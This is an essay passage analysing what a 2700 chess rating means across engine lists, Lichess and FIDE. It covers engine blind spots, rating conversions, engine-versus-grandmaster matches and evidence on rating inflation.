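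This game is a counterexample to the claim in the essay about Stockfish that Leela does no better in these positions. The largest network that Monroe and Chalmers trained, with 243 million parameters, gave the only drawing move a probability of 92.8% and estimated the chance of a draw at 76.3%. In another game, Leela trapped a rook with a pawn move, and Stockfish's evaluation did not show that it was worse off until several moves later, even though it searched hundreds of millions of positions. Monroe and Chalmers call their network's understanding humanlike. These examples show that at least one kind of chess program can recognize things that Stockfish misses, but that program, like Stockfish, can only play chess.

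Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, studied puzzles that people can solve but that are hard for engines, including positions named after the physicist Roger Penrose. They suggest that many of these puzzles are hard because they differ from anything in the engine's training. To test a remedy, they trained a varied team of players based on AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, which learned by playing against itself. Different members solved different puzzles, and the team solved more than AlphaZero alone. Choosing a suitable member for each opening also made the team 50 Elo points stronger than AlphaZero.

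Misjudging fortresses barely lowers an engine's rating. If it turned one in every hundred games between two equal engines from a win into a draw, the engine's score would fall from 50% to 49.5%, or about 3.5 Elo points. According to a comment on the Stockfish essay, developers accept a change only after it passes tests in games Stockfish plays against itself, and code for recognizing fortresses has not added enough strength to justify its complexity. The commenter thought it would not be hard to make a slightly weaker Stockfish without this blind spot. The essay's writer suggested in reply that the problem goes deeper. Some composed puzzles have solutions hundreds of moves long, which people can follow because every move is forced, while engines are overwhelmed by the number of alternatives.

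The essay is part of a debate about AI risk, and its main claim is that AI could defeat humanity without surpassing people at everything. The examples also help explain what a rating means. A rating averages over all the positions that come up in games, so two players with the same rating can have quite different weaknesses. One can safely assume that a person rated 2700 would recognize a locked position, but not that an engine with the same rating would.

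### Whether the argument covers general-purpose models

A 2700 rating could still be evidence of general ability in a general-purpose model, even though Deep Blue reached that level without general ability. Pocket calculators multiply perfectly, but a child's score on an arithmetic test is some evidence of the child's general ability, because the child learned to multiply with the same brain that learned to read.

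*How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* supports this reply even though McDermott thought Deep Blue had very little intelligence. He wrote that it was unintelligent "because it is so narrow". For example, it could not pick up a chess piece or talk about a game it had just won. He rejected the more common complaint that it searched blindly. He argued that any explanation of intelligence has to break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent, and that a grandmaster's brain would look equally blind if anyone could see its workings. His reason for calling Deep Blue unintelligent therefore doesn't apply to a language model that can explain a game it has just played and also draft a contract.

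Zahavy and colleagues note that AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) from scratch. Its success in three games is evidence that the learning method is general, but not that the resulting chess player is, because DeepMind trained a separate network for each game.

The narrow programs weaken the case for general-purpose models in one respect, because they show that a small, self-contained program can have the skill needed for 2700. Carlini's whole program ran in 64 megabytes, while a language model with four billion parameters needs about 4,000 megabytes even at one byte per parameter. A model of that size has plenty of room for a component that plays chess and contributes nothing to its other work. Training on enough games might produce one, or developers might insert one, as Queen's did.

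A general-purpose model can also play strong chess by writing or running an engine. The language models that adapted Stockfish for Carlini produced a much stronger player than any of the general-purpose models that Bhaskar and colleagues tested, which had to choose their own moves. Adapting the engine took knowledge of a thirty-year-old processor, its arithmetic and its memory limits, and that is a better sign of general ability than the resulting program's rating.

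## Whether an engine's 2700 equals a human 2700

Engine testers mostly hold that an engine's 2700 can't be compared exactly with a human 2700, because people and engines play in separate rating pools. In January 2026 the question came up on TalkChess, a forum for people who write and test chess programs. De Billoëz (2026), in *Real engine ELO*, noted that Stockfish 17.1 had almost 3800 points on a blitz list and 3600 on a rapid one. He thought one of the numbers had to be wrong, and asked what the engine would get in classical chess, where Carlsen had 2800. John Kominek, who measures engines as a hobby, replied that the lists were two unconnected pools and that each was accurate for its own players. He wrote that many people would like a program rated 2800 to be an even match for Caruana, but that rating systems built on paired games don't guarantee this.

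The developer of the engine Arasan gave a similar answer in 2020, in a thread Kaufman started titled *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?* He wrote that an engine could earn a proper FIDE rating by playing many different people in FIDE-rated tournaments. Without that, he saw little reason to expect engine lists to agree with FIDE ratings.

People and engines have played enough games against each other to compare their ratings roughly. An engine rated 2700 on CCRL, the best-documented engine list, probably plays at least as well as a person rated 2700 by FIDE. The two scales cross near 2700 and diverge on either side, so the ratings aren't equivalent at 2300 or 3700.

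### How CCRL rates engines

A group of testers founded the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL) in 2005, according to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Engine Rating Lists*. In CCRL's tests, two engines normally play 30 games, and testers avoid pairing engines more than about 400 points apart. Both engines use the same general opening book, which covers at most 12 moves a side. Testers switch off the engines' own opening books, and engines may not learn from earlier games or think during the opponent's turn. By May 2026 the blitz list covered 1,961,809 games by 2,782 programs, according to CCRL (2026). Stockfish 17.1, running on eight processors, led the list with a rating of 3792.

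The main list gives each engine 15 minutes for 40 moves on an Intel i7-4770K desktop processor. Testers own different computers, so they time a fixed version of Stockfish on their own machine and adjust the clock to match. An earlier version of the conditions used the engine Crafty for this. Engines got 40 minutes for 40 moves on a computer that finished Crafty's built-in test in 48 seconds, and 46 minutes on one that took 55 seconds.

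A CCRL rating describes how an engine plays on a particular computer with a particular amount of time. In the 2019 TalkChess thread *CCRL scaling versus human player*, Jonathan Rosenthal said he would bet on Carlsen against the engine Minic if Minic ran on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny, cheap computer, but on Minic if it had the hardware used in engine championships.

FIDE moves a player's rating a little after each result. CCRL calculates all its ratings together, choosing the ones that make the recorded results most probable. A program called Ordo uses the simplest version of this method, adjusting the ratings until every engine's expected scores add up to the points it actually won. An engine that scored 60 out of 100 against opponents rated 2600 has a performance rating of 2670. But its opponents' ratings depend on their own results, including those against this engine, so the program has to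 adjust all the ratings together.

Kominek argues that ratings calculated this way can't inflate as human ratings can. Human ratings can drift because each one updates an earlier one and because new players join with uncertain ratings. But as on any Elo scale, the fit determines only the differences between ratings, so the whole list could be shifted up or down. CCRL's testing conditions don't mention any human results or fixed-rating engine that would set the list's level.

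The width of the scale also depends on a choice, namely how the calculation treats draws. CCRL uses a program called Bayeselo, which gives each outcome its own probability. Leaving aside the advantage of playing White, an engine with a lead of *d* points has these chances:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − d)/400))

P(loss) = 1 / (1 + 10^((D + d)/400))

The remaining probability is the chance of a draw, and D sets how common draws are. The program's default for D was about 97, which implies that equal engines draw 27% of their games. CCRL's testers found that equal opponents on their slower list had drawn 49.59% of their games (*CCRL question re bayeselo*, 2024). Matching that rate requires a D of about 192, which makes the same results imply wider rating gaps.

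In January 2024 CCRL recalculated all its rating lists using values taken from its own games. Vanthoor (2024), in *CCRL rating list*, noticed that many engines in the middle and lower parts of the blitz list had dropped by about 120 points, while some near the top had gained. He had expected his own engine, Rustic, to be at 2170 and now expected about 2050. Larry Kaufman, who helped develop the engine Komodo, estimated that the recalculation had moved ratings a little over 10% further from a point near 3000. On that estimate, an engine rated 2700 would have dropped to about 2670 without any change in how it played.

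### The Swedish list

The Swedish list, SSDF, was meant to match human ratings. It began in the 1980s with dedicated chess computers, whose buyers wanted to know how the machines compared with masters. Its games were played at tournament speed, and *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2020-12* still used games with two hours per player for the first 40 moves. When the testers moved to faster computers, they kept the scale continuous by playing old machines against new ones. AI Impacts used this list to work out when engines passed the best humans.

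The testers compared the list with results against people and repeatedly found it too high. According to the record Kominek quotes, they lowered it by 49 points in 1985 and then by 23 more, by about 20 in 1986, by 3 in 1987, by 18 in 1988 and by 70 in 1989. In 2000 they took off another 100 because the leading programs looked too strong compared with people. The corrections total about 280 points.

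Every correction lowered the ratings, as we would expect if engines beat weaker engines more reliably than they beat weaker people. Each new program earned its rating by beating older programs. If a 400-point lead over an older engine corresponds to only 300 points in games against humans, a list that matched human ratings when the older engine was on top would be 100 points too high for the newer one. Kominek adds that the testers never had as many games against humans as they would have liked, so some of the corrections may only have fixed errors in earlier estimates.

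### Why the scales stretch differently

Extra time narrows the gap between two strong engines, because both make fewer mistakes. Kominek measured different versions of Stockfish against each other with a fixed number of nodes per move. From version 12 onwards, the gaps were widest between about 16,000 and 262,000 nodes. He estimates that an engine on championship hardware examines about two billion nodes per move in blitz and well over a hundred billion in classical chess, where the gaps are much smaller. Faster hardware also narrows the gap. These effects explain how Stockfish can be rated 200 points higher on a blitz list than on a rapid one without either list being wrong.

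Draws put a limit on how far apart two players can be. Suppose that a share *q* of games ends in a draw however strong the better player is, and that the better player wins all the rest. That player's average score is then

(1 − q) + q/2 = 1 − q/2

The opponent's average is q/2. Turning the Elo formula round, a player who scores E has a lead of 400·log10(E/(1 − E)) points, so the largest possible gap is

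400 · log10((1 − q/2) / (q/2))

If half of all games are bound to be drawn, the better player scores at most 75%, even without making a mistake. That is a 3-to-1 score ratio, which limits the rating gap to 191 points. The limit is 512 points if 10% of games are bound to be drawn, and 70 points if 80% are.

CCRL's figure of 49.59% is the draw rate between equal engines. A much stronger engine would win some of those games, so the figure doesn't put CCRL's own limit at 191. But the limit does affect engines that play well enough to hold some positions against any opponent. Kominek found this in an experiment where, above 262,000 nodes per move, each version of Stockfish played only against itself with more or fewer nodes. Stockfish 10 and 11 climbed past 4000 with no sign of levelling off, while versions 12 to 15.1, which evaluate positions with a neural network, levelled off around 3600. The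 newer versions would have easily beaten the old ones in a direct match, but they could always draw from some of the starting positions, which limited how far a stronger copy's rating could rise above a weaker one's.

The rating gap between engines also depends on the starting position. Kominek used a set of 324 positions in which the pieces behind the pawns stand in different orders, and compared ten top engines with twelve that were about 160 points weaker overall. The top group was about 240 points ahead from some positions and about 84 from others. The normal starting position was the third worst at separating the two groups. *Why is CCRL Outdated when it comes to Stockfish?* (2024), by a CCRL tester, also attributes the high draw rate at the top of the list to balanced openings and to engines that search too deeply to outplay each other.

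A rating list can still span thousands of points, because the limit applies only to two players who meet. Stockfish can be rated 1,000 points above an engine it has never played, through a chain of opponents each somewhat weaker than the last, but a direct match might produce a much smaller gap. Peter Berger, another contributor to De Billoëz's thread, sometimes plays the latest Stockfish and Leela against the old engine Crafty from the normal starting position, and Crafty always gets at least one draw in about ten games. One draw and nine losses corresponds to a gap of 512 points.

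Human results also depart from the formula. In *Sonas Final Report as of 11 JAN 2024*, the statistician Jeff Sonas told FIDE's qualification commission that its ratings were "too spread out" and exaggerated the differences between players. Stronger players therefore score less against weaker ones than the formula predicts. Kominek suspects that this is partly because people take quick draws when it suits them, for example to secure third prize in the last round, while an engine plays on.

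### Converting an engine rating to a human one

Kai Laskos proposed a rule of thumb in about early 2016, in the TalkChess thread *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems*:

FIDE rating = 0.70 × CCRL rating + 840

| CCRL rating | 0.70 × CCRL | Estimated FIDE rating |
|---|---|---|
| 2300 | 1610 | 2450 |
| 2700 | 1890 | 2730 |
| 3653 | 2557 | 3397 |

CCRL and human ratings agree at 2800. Below that, an engine is stronger against people than its CCRL rating suggests, and above it, weaker. Taken at face value, a rating of 3653, roughly that of the best engines on CCRL's slower list, would mean that Carlsen, at 2804, scores less than one point in 100 games. Converted to the human scale, the rating becomes 3397, and he would score about three. The conversion matters less for Carlini's estimate of 3300 at classical speed for a modern engine on a 1990s desktop computer. If his scale resembles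 CCRL's, the estimate becomes 3150, still more than 300 points above Kasparov's rating.

Games against grandmasters give some support to the factor of 0.70. Kaufman had organised matches for grandmasters against Rybka, a leading engine of the late 2000s, and later against Komodo. Komodo was about 300 points stronger on engine lists, but its results against people were only about 200 points better. He had himself recommended a factor of 0.75 a quarter of a century earlier. He thought engine lists exaggerate differences partly because testers choose the openings at random, whereas a weaker human often aims for a drawish one.

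The rest of the evidence is thin. Laskos proposed his rule in reply to a contributor called nimh, who had fitted a curve using the quality of moves in engine and human games. Laskos tested a straight line and a curve against nimh's data. The test mildly rejected the line and narrowly allowed the curve, but he called both results unreliable because he had only about half the data points he needed, and he kept his own rule for the time being. Guenther Simon then showed how much nimh's estimates had changed between two versions. The earlier version converted a CCRL rating of 1500 to 2080 on the FIDE scale, and the later one converted it to 624. For a CCRL rating of 2700, they gave 2860 and 2924, both far above the 2730 that Laskos's rule gives.

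A few human results at lower levels can serve as a check on Laskos's rule. Chris Tatham, who once had an official rating of 1456, scored 28% against his own engine, which CCRL rated 1441. That score puts the engine about 164 points above him, or at 1620 at most, since he thought he had become weaker. The rule gives 1849, which is too high. For the Mephisto Roma, a chess computer of the 1980s, the rule's figure is too low. The Roma's CCRL rating of about 1575 converts to 1943, but a list with closer links to human tournaments put the machine at 2075. These checks are limited, because Tatham knew his engine's weaknesses and few machines can have a reliable rating on both kinds of list.

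Near the top, the testers disagree by about 100 points. In the 2019 thread, Laskos said that a CCRL rating of 2800 roughly equals a FIDE rating of 2800, and that an engine gains another 100 to 150 points against people in blitz. In its continuation, *CCRL scaling versus human player* (2019), Kaufman repeated his view that CCRL is conservative and that an engine rated 2700 there would earn more than 2800 from FIDE. He cited Junior 5, which performed at 2700 in nine games against top players in 1998 on a much slower computer. He thought it would get no more than 2600 on CCRL. He also thought 0.85 might be a better factor for CCRL's slower list, because Bayeselo already squeezes the ratings together.

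The 2024 recalculation largely ended that squeezing, so the rule needs adjusting. If it moved ratings 10% further from 3000, an engine rated 2700 today would have been rated about 2727 before, which the rule converts to roughly 2750.

The Computer Chess Index (2026) has tried a similar conversion to Lichess ratings. It runs its own engine matches, gives a program that moves at random a rating of zero, and has put a set of engines on Lichess as bots, or automated players. In May 2026 it offered this approximation:

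Lichess rating ≈ CCI rating / 1.8225 + 987

A difference of 100 points on the index is then worth only about 55 on Lichess, compared with Laskos's 70, and a rating of 2700 on the index becomes about 2470. The formula fits the strongest bots fairly well. It predicts 2952 for a version of Stockfish rated 3582 on the index, and the bot's blitz rating was 2981. It is often inaccurate for lower-rated bots. Zeppelin 1.4.0 was rated 2217 on the index, which should give 2204 on Lichess, but its blitz rating was 1961. Sykora was rated 2484, which should give 2350, but its blitz rating was 2521. The index's makers said the two scales were not directly comparable and had not adopted the formula as a final calibration.

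### Matches between engines and strong players

World champion Vladimir Kramnik lost 2–4 to Deep Fritz 10 in a six-game match in Bonn in 2006. A score of 4 out of 6 corresponds to a rating lead of 120 points. Kramnik was rated about 2750, so the program performed at about 2870, compared with its CCRL rating of 2830. The estimate is rough because there were so few games. Half a point more for Kramnik would have cut the lead to 58 points, and half a point less would have raised it to 191.

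Kaufman considers it effectively a handicap match. Kramnik could see the program's opening book during the games, had a copy to practise against for months beforehand, and faced a version whose tables of perfect endgame play covered positions with at most five pieces. Kasparov and Kramnik had not received such concessions in their matches against other engines. Kaufman believes that without them, and on CCRL's standard hardware, Deep Fritz 10 would have beaten even Carlsen easily.

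Vincent Lejeune lists the results of Fritz programs against leading players in Kaufman's 2020 thread:

| Year | Program | Opponents | Program's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Deep Fritz | Kramnik | 4 out of 8 |
| 2003 | X3D Fritz | Kasparov | 2 out of 4 |
| 2004 | Fritz 8 | Ponomariov, Karjakin, Topalov | 3.5 out of 4 |
| 2005 | Fritz 9 | Kasimdzhanov, Ponomariov, Khalifman | 2 out of 4 |
| 2006 | Deep Fritz 10 | Kramnik | 4 out of 6 |

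Together the programs scored 15.5 out of 26, or about 60%, which corresponds to a lead of 68 rating points with a margin of error of around 100. If their opponents averaged 2750, the programs performed at about 2820. In 2020 CCRL rated Fritz 8 at 2700, Fritz 9 at 2742 and Deep Fritz 10 at 2830. These matches are the best evidence that a CCRL rating in the 2700s corresponded to a human rating at least as high, although each program ran on whatever hardware its match allowed.

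A second engine list, the Chess Engines Grand Tournament (CEGT), rated the same programs very differently, with Deep Fritz 10 at 2659 and Fritz 8 at 2506. Ed Schröder, who wrote the engine Rebel, reports that Rebel Century drew a four-game match in 2001 with Loek van Wely, whose rating he gives as 2714. CCRL later rated the program 2543 and CEGT rated it 2379. Lejeune concluded that CCRL was much more realistic than CEGT. Both lists still gave lower ratings than the engines' results against humans implied.

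Grandmasters have had White in some matches against engines. Joel Benjamin, rated near 2600, had White in all eight of his games against Rybka and drew two. A score of one out of eight corresponds to a rating gap of 338 points. Adding about 36 points for White, the advantage that the CCRL testers measured between engines, puts Rybka at nearly 3000, which is also Kaufman's estimate. Kaufman had prepared an opening book that avoided easy draws, and thought that Benjamin might have drawn several more games against a normal one. In a match between Komodo and a grandmaster rated above 2600, Komodo had no book and far less time, and the grandmaster drew the first game easily. Komodo then won two games from a set opening with a drawish reputation.

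Once engines were much stronger than any person, organisers began removing some of the engines' pieces at the start, which chess players call giving odds. In 2020 Smerdon beat Komodo 5–1 when the engine played without one of its knights (title of a news report by Doggers, in the *'AI chess' directory*). A score of 5 out of 6 corresponds to a rating lead of about 280 points, so the knight was worth about 280 points more than the rating gap between Komodo and Smerdon.

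Turning that into a rating for Komodo requires knowing how many rating points a knight is worth, which depends on who is playing. A knight counts as about three pawns. For ordinary online players, Lichess puts the chance of winning with a three-pawn lead at 75%, which is equivalent to 192 points. If a knight were worth that much in this match, Smerdon would have been the stronger player even without the extra knight, which is absurd. For strong engines, Monroe and Chalmers put the chance at over 99%, which is equivalent to at least 800 points and would make Komodo at least 520 points stronger than Smerdon. The right figure for a grandmaster lies somewhere between, so the match shows only that Komodo was not strong enough to make up for a knight.

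Blitz games without odds give a more direct estimate. Chess.com lets people play Komodo at numbered levels, and the highest uses the engine's full strength on one processor thread. Kaufman reported in 2019 that Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, had scored one point in about 20 games at that level. That score corresponds to a rating gap of 512 points, and Kaufman put the program at about 3400 on FIDE's blitz scale. He estimated it at 2750 two levels lower, where it still scored well above 50% against grandmasters. He suggested that the level numbers would be a useful scale for other engines, except at the top, where some players had lowered the program's rating by using computers to beat it.

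Humans may also do better against engines than ratings predict by choosing positions that engines handle badly. In the 2016 thread, nimh pointed out that this works in closed positions, where a person can build up slowly before the engine sees the danger, but not in open ones, where the engine calculates further than the person. The advantage shrinks as engines search more deeply, so it was probably larger against the programs of 2002 to 2006 than it would be today. Results from those matches may therefore understate how well a modern engine with the same CCRL rating would do against humans.

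### Lichess blitz and FIDE

Lichess and FIDE both rate people, but 2700 is much easier to reach on Lichess. Lichess starts new players at 1500 and uses Glicko-2, a descendant of the Elo system. The median ratings that Bhaskar and colleagues give for titled players allow a rough comparison with FIDE:

| Title | FIDE rating usually required | Median Lichess blitz rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
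| FIDE master | 2300 | 2470 | 170 |
| International master | 2400 | 2560 | 160 |
| Grandmaster | 2500 | 2730 | 230 |

Interpolating between the rows gives a FIDE rating of about 2480 for a Lichess blitz rating of 2700. The three medians span 260 points on Lichess, while the title requirements span 200. If the same ratio holds at higher ratings, a player with a FIDE rating of 2700 would have a Lichess blitz rating of about 3000. *Lichess Blitz rating to FIDE rating*, another TalkChess thread, also describes the Lichess scale as expanded.

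These figures could be off by 100 points or more. Grandmasters keep the title for life, so the median grandmaster may well be rated below 2500 today. The Lichess median also covers only titled players who choose to play blitz there, and some people are much better at fast chess than slow chess.

A better calculation would not remove the difference between the pools. In *Exact Ratings for Everyone on Lichess*, Zabulionis (2023) used Ordo to calculate ratings from all the games played on the site in November 2023 at once. He used only one month of games because people, unlike engines, improve. His ratings describe the site's players more accurately than its running ratings do, but they still only compare Lichess players with one another.

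### One network with two ratings

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, built a network that plays chess without searching and was rated 2895 on Lichess against people and 2299 against bots. They wanted to know whether a network could learn to judge moves as well as an engine that searches. They had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in positions from 10 million human Lichess games, spending 50 milliseconds on each move, which produced about 15 billion examples. The network, which has 270 million parameters, learned to predict these estimates from the position and the proposed move. To play, it rates every legal move and chooses the best one.

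The same network is rated 2895 against people and 2299 against bots. The first rating is 165 points above the median grandmaster's, and the second is below the median FIDE master's, though that comparison mixes two pools of players. If both ratings were on one scale, the 596-point difference would mean that the network playing people should score 97% against the identical network playing bots.

Ruoss and colleagues suggest three explanations for the network's lower rating against bots than against people. First, people resign when they are losing badly, while bots play on, and the network sometimes failed to finish off winning positions. It cannot remember its previous moves, so it may switch between two winning plans and never complete either. The researchers partly fixed this by having Stockfish confirm the choice when the network gave each of its five best moves more than a 99% chance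 of winning. Second, few people on Lichess play bots, so the same rating may not indicate the same strength in both groups. Third, a chess master who looked at the games found occasional tactical mistakes, which a bot may punish more severely than a person does. Ruoss and colleagues did not establish how much each explanation contributes.

The researchers used the lower rating, 2299, as the anchor for a tournament among their own networks, Stockfish, and versions of AlphaZero and Leela, in which each pair played 400 games. Leela with a small search scored 2858, and Stockfish with 50 milliseconds per legal move scored 2711. If they had used 2895 as the anchor, the same game results would have made every rating 596 points higher, putting Leela at 3454 and Stockfish at 3307.

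Wizwand's *Chess Playing Strength on Chess Tournament 200 games per pair (test)* (2026) also lists Ruoss and colleagues' network at exactly 2299, below a searchless Leela network at 2466. The Leela network's label points to the design described in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), which reports that the design added more than 100 points to Leela's strength as a full engine and helped it beat Stockfish in major computer tournaments. The exact match at 2299 suggests that the organisers used the earlier rating as their anchor rather than measuring it again. Only the 167-point lead is therefore new information, and the level of both ratings still comes from the bots that Ruoss and colleagues' network played on Lichess.

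### What 2700 means on each scale

The conversions below are for 2700 only. Those for engine lists also assume the list's own hardware and time limit.

| Scale | Pool | What a rating of 2700 corresponds to | Main weakness of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDE classical | people, slow games | about the 33rd-best active player in June 2026 | human ratings may drift over time |
| Lichess blitz, against people | people, fast online games | just below the median grandmaster, or about 2480 FIDE | title requirements stand in for players' current ratings |
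| Lichess blitz, against bots | programs on Lichess | about the level of Stockfish 16 with 50 milliseconds per legal move (2713) | few games link bots to people |
| CCRL before 2024 | engines | 2730 FIDE by Laskos's rule, over 2800 in Kaufman's view | small matches, mostly from 1998 to 2006 |
| CCRL since 2024 | engines | about 2750 FIDE by Laskos's rule | relies on Kaufman's estimate of the rescaling |
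| CEGT in 2020 | engines | slightly above Deep Fritz 10 (2659), which beat Kramnik 4–2 | one short match, with handicaps |
| Computer Chess Index | engines | about 2470 on Lichess | provisional formula that misses some bots by over 200 points |

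## Whether human ratings have inflated

If the strength of a 2700-rated player has changed over the years, a comparison between a program and "a 2700 player" depends on the date. The estimate of 2700 for Deep Blue dates from the 1990s, and the matches that connect engine lists with human ratings took place between 1998 and 2006. If ratings have inflated since then, a 2700 player today is weaker than one was then, and those programs would earn higher ratings against today's players. Deflation would have the opposite effect.

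Studies of the moves played have found little rating drift near 2700, and FIDE has been trying to fix deflation. People still commonly allege 150 points of inflation, according to Regan's University at Buffalo seminar notes, *CSE702 Week 3*. The debate continues, and Howard (2026) asks in *Recent scientific research on chess skill and its development* whether players are really getting stronger.

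### How points enter and leave the pool

When two players have the same K-factor, one gains exactly what the other loses, so the total number of rating points changes only when people join or leave. Suppose a girl joins at 1400, her true strength, improves steadily and retires at 1800. She has taken 400 points from opponents who play as well as before, so their ratings have deflated. If a man joins at 2000 with the strength of a 1700 player and quits at 1700, he leaves his opponents 300 extra points, and their ratings now overstate their strength.

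Unequal K-factors reduce the deflation that improving players cause. FIDE (2023) sets K at 40 for a player's first 30 games, and for juniors below 2300 until the end of the year they turn 18. Other players have a K of 20 until they reach 2400 and 10 after that. A teenager with a K of 40 who gains 400 points against adults with a K of 20 takes only 200 points from them, and the other 200 are new. But two equally rated teenagers who improve at the same rate gain no points by drawing with each other, even though both are stronger.

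The rating floor determines how much of a player's improvement happens after they enter the rating pool. For many years FIDE's floor was 2200, so people did most of their learning before they had a FIDE rating. It later fell as low as 1000, which brought in many children and beginners who still had most of their improvement ahead of them.

### More players at 2700 or weaker play at 2700

Regan, Macieja and Haworth, in *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances*, point out that a rating indicates both a place in the world ranking and a level of skill. In 1981 the highest rating was Anatoly Karpov's 2695. By 2011, 45 players were rated 2700 or higher, and last June 33 active players were. A 2700 rating used to mark a contender for the world title but no longer does, so it has clearly inflated as a measure of rank.

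A 2700 rating has inflated as a measure of skill only if the players who hold it now play worse than those who held it in the past. A rise in the number of players above 2700 doesn't prove inflation, because the number would also rise if more people became very good at chess.

### What the moves show

Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, tested whether ratings had inflated by having an engine judge old and new games. They used classical games from 1976–79, 1991–94 and 2006–09 in which both players were rated within about 10 points of a round number such as 2600. Each group contained roughly 5,000 to 25,000 positions. The engine, Rybka 3, evaluated up to 50 moves in each position to a nominal depth of 13 plies. Regan and Haworth left out the first eight moves of every game, repeated positions, and positions in which one side was more than three pawns ahead.

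They then fitted a model of how often players choose inferior moves. If the best move has probability p₀, a move that is worse by δ has probability

p = p₀^(1/y), where y = e^(−(δ/s)^c)

Here δ is the difference in pawns, scaled down when one side is already ahead or behind. The probabilities of all the moves must add up to 1. The number *s* stands for sensitivity, and a player with a low *s* notices small differences. The number *c* stands for consistency, and a high *c* makes bad moves rarer. Suppose a level position offers only two moves, one of them 65 centipawns worse than the other. The model gives the worse move a probability of about 14% with the values fitted to players at 2700 in 2006–09, and about 20% with those for 2200.

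Regan and colleagues turned each pair of values into a rating by calculating the average error that such a player would make over one common set of positions. They matched the errors to the ratings of 2006–09 with a straight line:

intrinsic rating = 3571 − 15,413 × expected error per move

Players rated 2700 had an expected error of 0.0572, which corresponds to an intrinsic rating of 2689. The table shows the intrinsic ratings after smoothing the fitted values.

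| FIDE rating | 1976–79 | 1991–94 | 2006–09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2700 | too few games | 2659 | 2698 |
| 2600 | 2609 | 2609 | 2589 |
| 2500 | 2547 | 2537 | 2528 |
| 2400 | 2406 | 2406 | 2435 |
| 2300 | 2257 | 2248 | 2304 |

If ratings had inflated, the numbers would fall from left to right. They fall by about 20 points at 2600 and 2500, but rise by 29 at 2400, 47 at 2300 and 39 at 2700. Players rated 2700 in the early 1990s therefore made slightly worse moves than those with the same rating fifteen years later. Without smoothing, the rise at 2700 is 60 points and the fall at 2500 is 49.

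Tournaments gave a similar result. Regan and colleagues grouped events by the players' average rating and plotted the average error per move for each year. In events with an average rating above 2650, errors became somewhat smaller after 1990, which suggests mild deflation.

The method has several weaknesses. Regan and Haworth estimated that Rybka at this depth would play at only 2650 to 2700, so the engine was no stronger than the best players it evaluated. They gave no confidence intervals, and ratings from single events vary widely. Karpov had an intrinsic rating of 2569 at the Linares tournament in 1993 and 2917 there a year later. Regan and colleagues also thought that the model might favor positional players over tactical ones, because it ignores how difficult a player makes the game for the opponent.

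Opening preparation also matters when ratings serve as evidence of analytical ability. Regan and colleagues considered the objection that Karpov and his rival Viktor Korchnoi would have played 50 to 100 points better with modern databases. They replied that they were measuring the quality of the moves, wherever the moves came from. Modern players often memorize openings well beyond the eighth move, so some of the moves credited to them come from preparation with an engine. Equal move quality therefore doesn't guarantee that a 2700 player today analyses as well at the board as one did in 1991.

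Later work has not overturned the result. However, Haworth, Biswas and Regan, in *A Comparative Review of Skill Assessment*, listed the absence of inflation among several counter-intuitive findings that needed further investigation. Regan's seminar notes describe top ratings as "remarkably stable" from the late 1970s up to 2011–2015, at least in Europe, where most recorded games take place. His reliable data stop at the end of 2019, before the pandemic disrupted the link between ratings and skill.

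*How Should Chess Players Be Rated?* (Koppe, 2017) describes a comparison of the world champions by Jean-Marc Alliot, a computer scientist in Toulouse, who used the much stronger engine Stockfish. It evaluated more than two million positions from 26,000 games, covering every champion since Wilhelm Steinitz in the nineteenth century. This took 62,000 hours of computing, or nearly two minutes per position. Alliot estimated how likely each champion was to make a mistake in a given position and simulated matches between them. The model predicted that Carlsen would beat all the others, while Bobby Fischer, champion in the 1970s, came third, ahead of Viswanathan Anand, a champion of the 2000s. It also predicted the results of real matches between champions better than Elo ratings did.

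The study fits the view that the best players' ratings have risen because they play better. But it compares individual players rather than rating levels, and world champions are a tiny and unusual sample of the people who reach 2700.

Current move-based rankings can't settle the question either. In the November 2026 list from ChessDS, Javokhir Sindarov had an XPAR of 2898 and an Elo rating of 2778. Of the first 48 players, only Nakamura had an XPAR below his Elo rating. If XPAR were on FIDE's scale, this gap would suggest that FIDE ratings had deflated by around 100 points. But the level of a move-based scale depends on how its makers calibrated it, and the list is sorted by XPAR, which exaggerates the gap.

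### Deflation lower down the scale

The clearest distortion in FIDE's ratings is among ordinary players. In *Compression and Calculation Improvements*, Sonas (2024) examined five years of classical games and found that players with a 200-point advantage scored 68%, the result expected from a 131-point lead, instead of the predicted 76%. Against opponents rated near 1400, players rated near 1000 performed at 1144 and players rated near 2000 performed at 1731, so a rating gap of about 1,000 points corresponded to a performance gap of 587.

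Sonas blames deflation on the formula for first ratings. From 2010 to 2013, 46% of new ratings were between 1600 and 1899. New players who started very low tended to gain points, those who started high tended to lose them, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. After 2015, the most common starting ratings were between 1000 and 1199, and players who started in that range gained points from the rest of the pool almost immediately. Sonas estimated that deflation had removed about 110 million points in total.

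Young players improve and older ones decline, which could produce the same pattern without any fault in the rating system. Macieja, who had worked with Regan on the study of intrinsic ratings, raised this concern about fast-improving juniors. In a supplementary report, also titled *Compression and Calculation Improvements*, Sonas (2023) repeated the analysis using only players aged 20 to 38, whose results had matched their ratings from 2015 to 2021. The correction needed between 1000 and 2000 fell only from about 42% to 38%.

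Sonas also argued that deflation had reached strong players. The number of players rated 2600 or higher fell from 269 in November 2020 to 234 in October 2023, while the number above 2700 held at about 40. Elite players mostly play each other, so deflation would reach them last. The grandmaster Michal Krasenkow opposed the plan to add points. He and Sonas agreed that the number of new grandmaster titles had hardly changed, but Sonas thought it should have risen, because the number of players rated between 2000 and 2399 had grown from about 44,000 in 2004 to 66,000 in 2019.

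Regan and colleagues had explained the lack of growth differently. They fitted the number of players above 2200 to a logistic curve, which biologists use for animal populations with limited resources:

N(t) = Nmax / (1 + a·e^(−bt))

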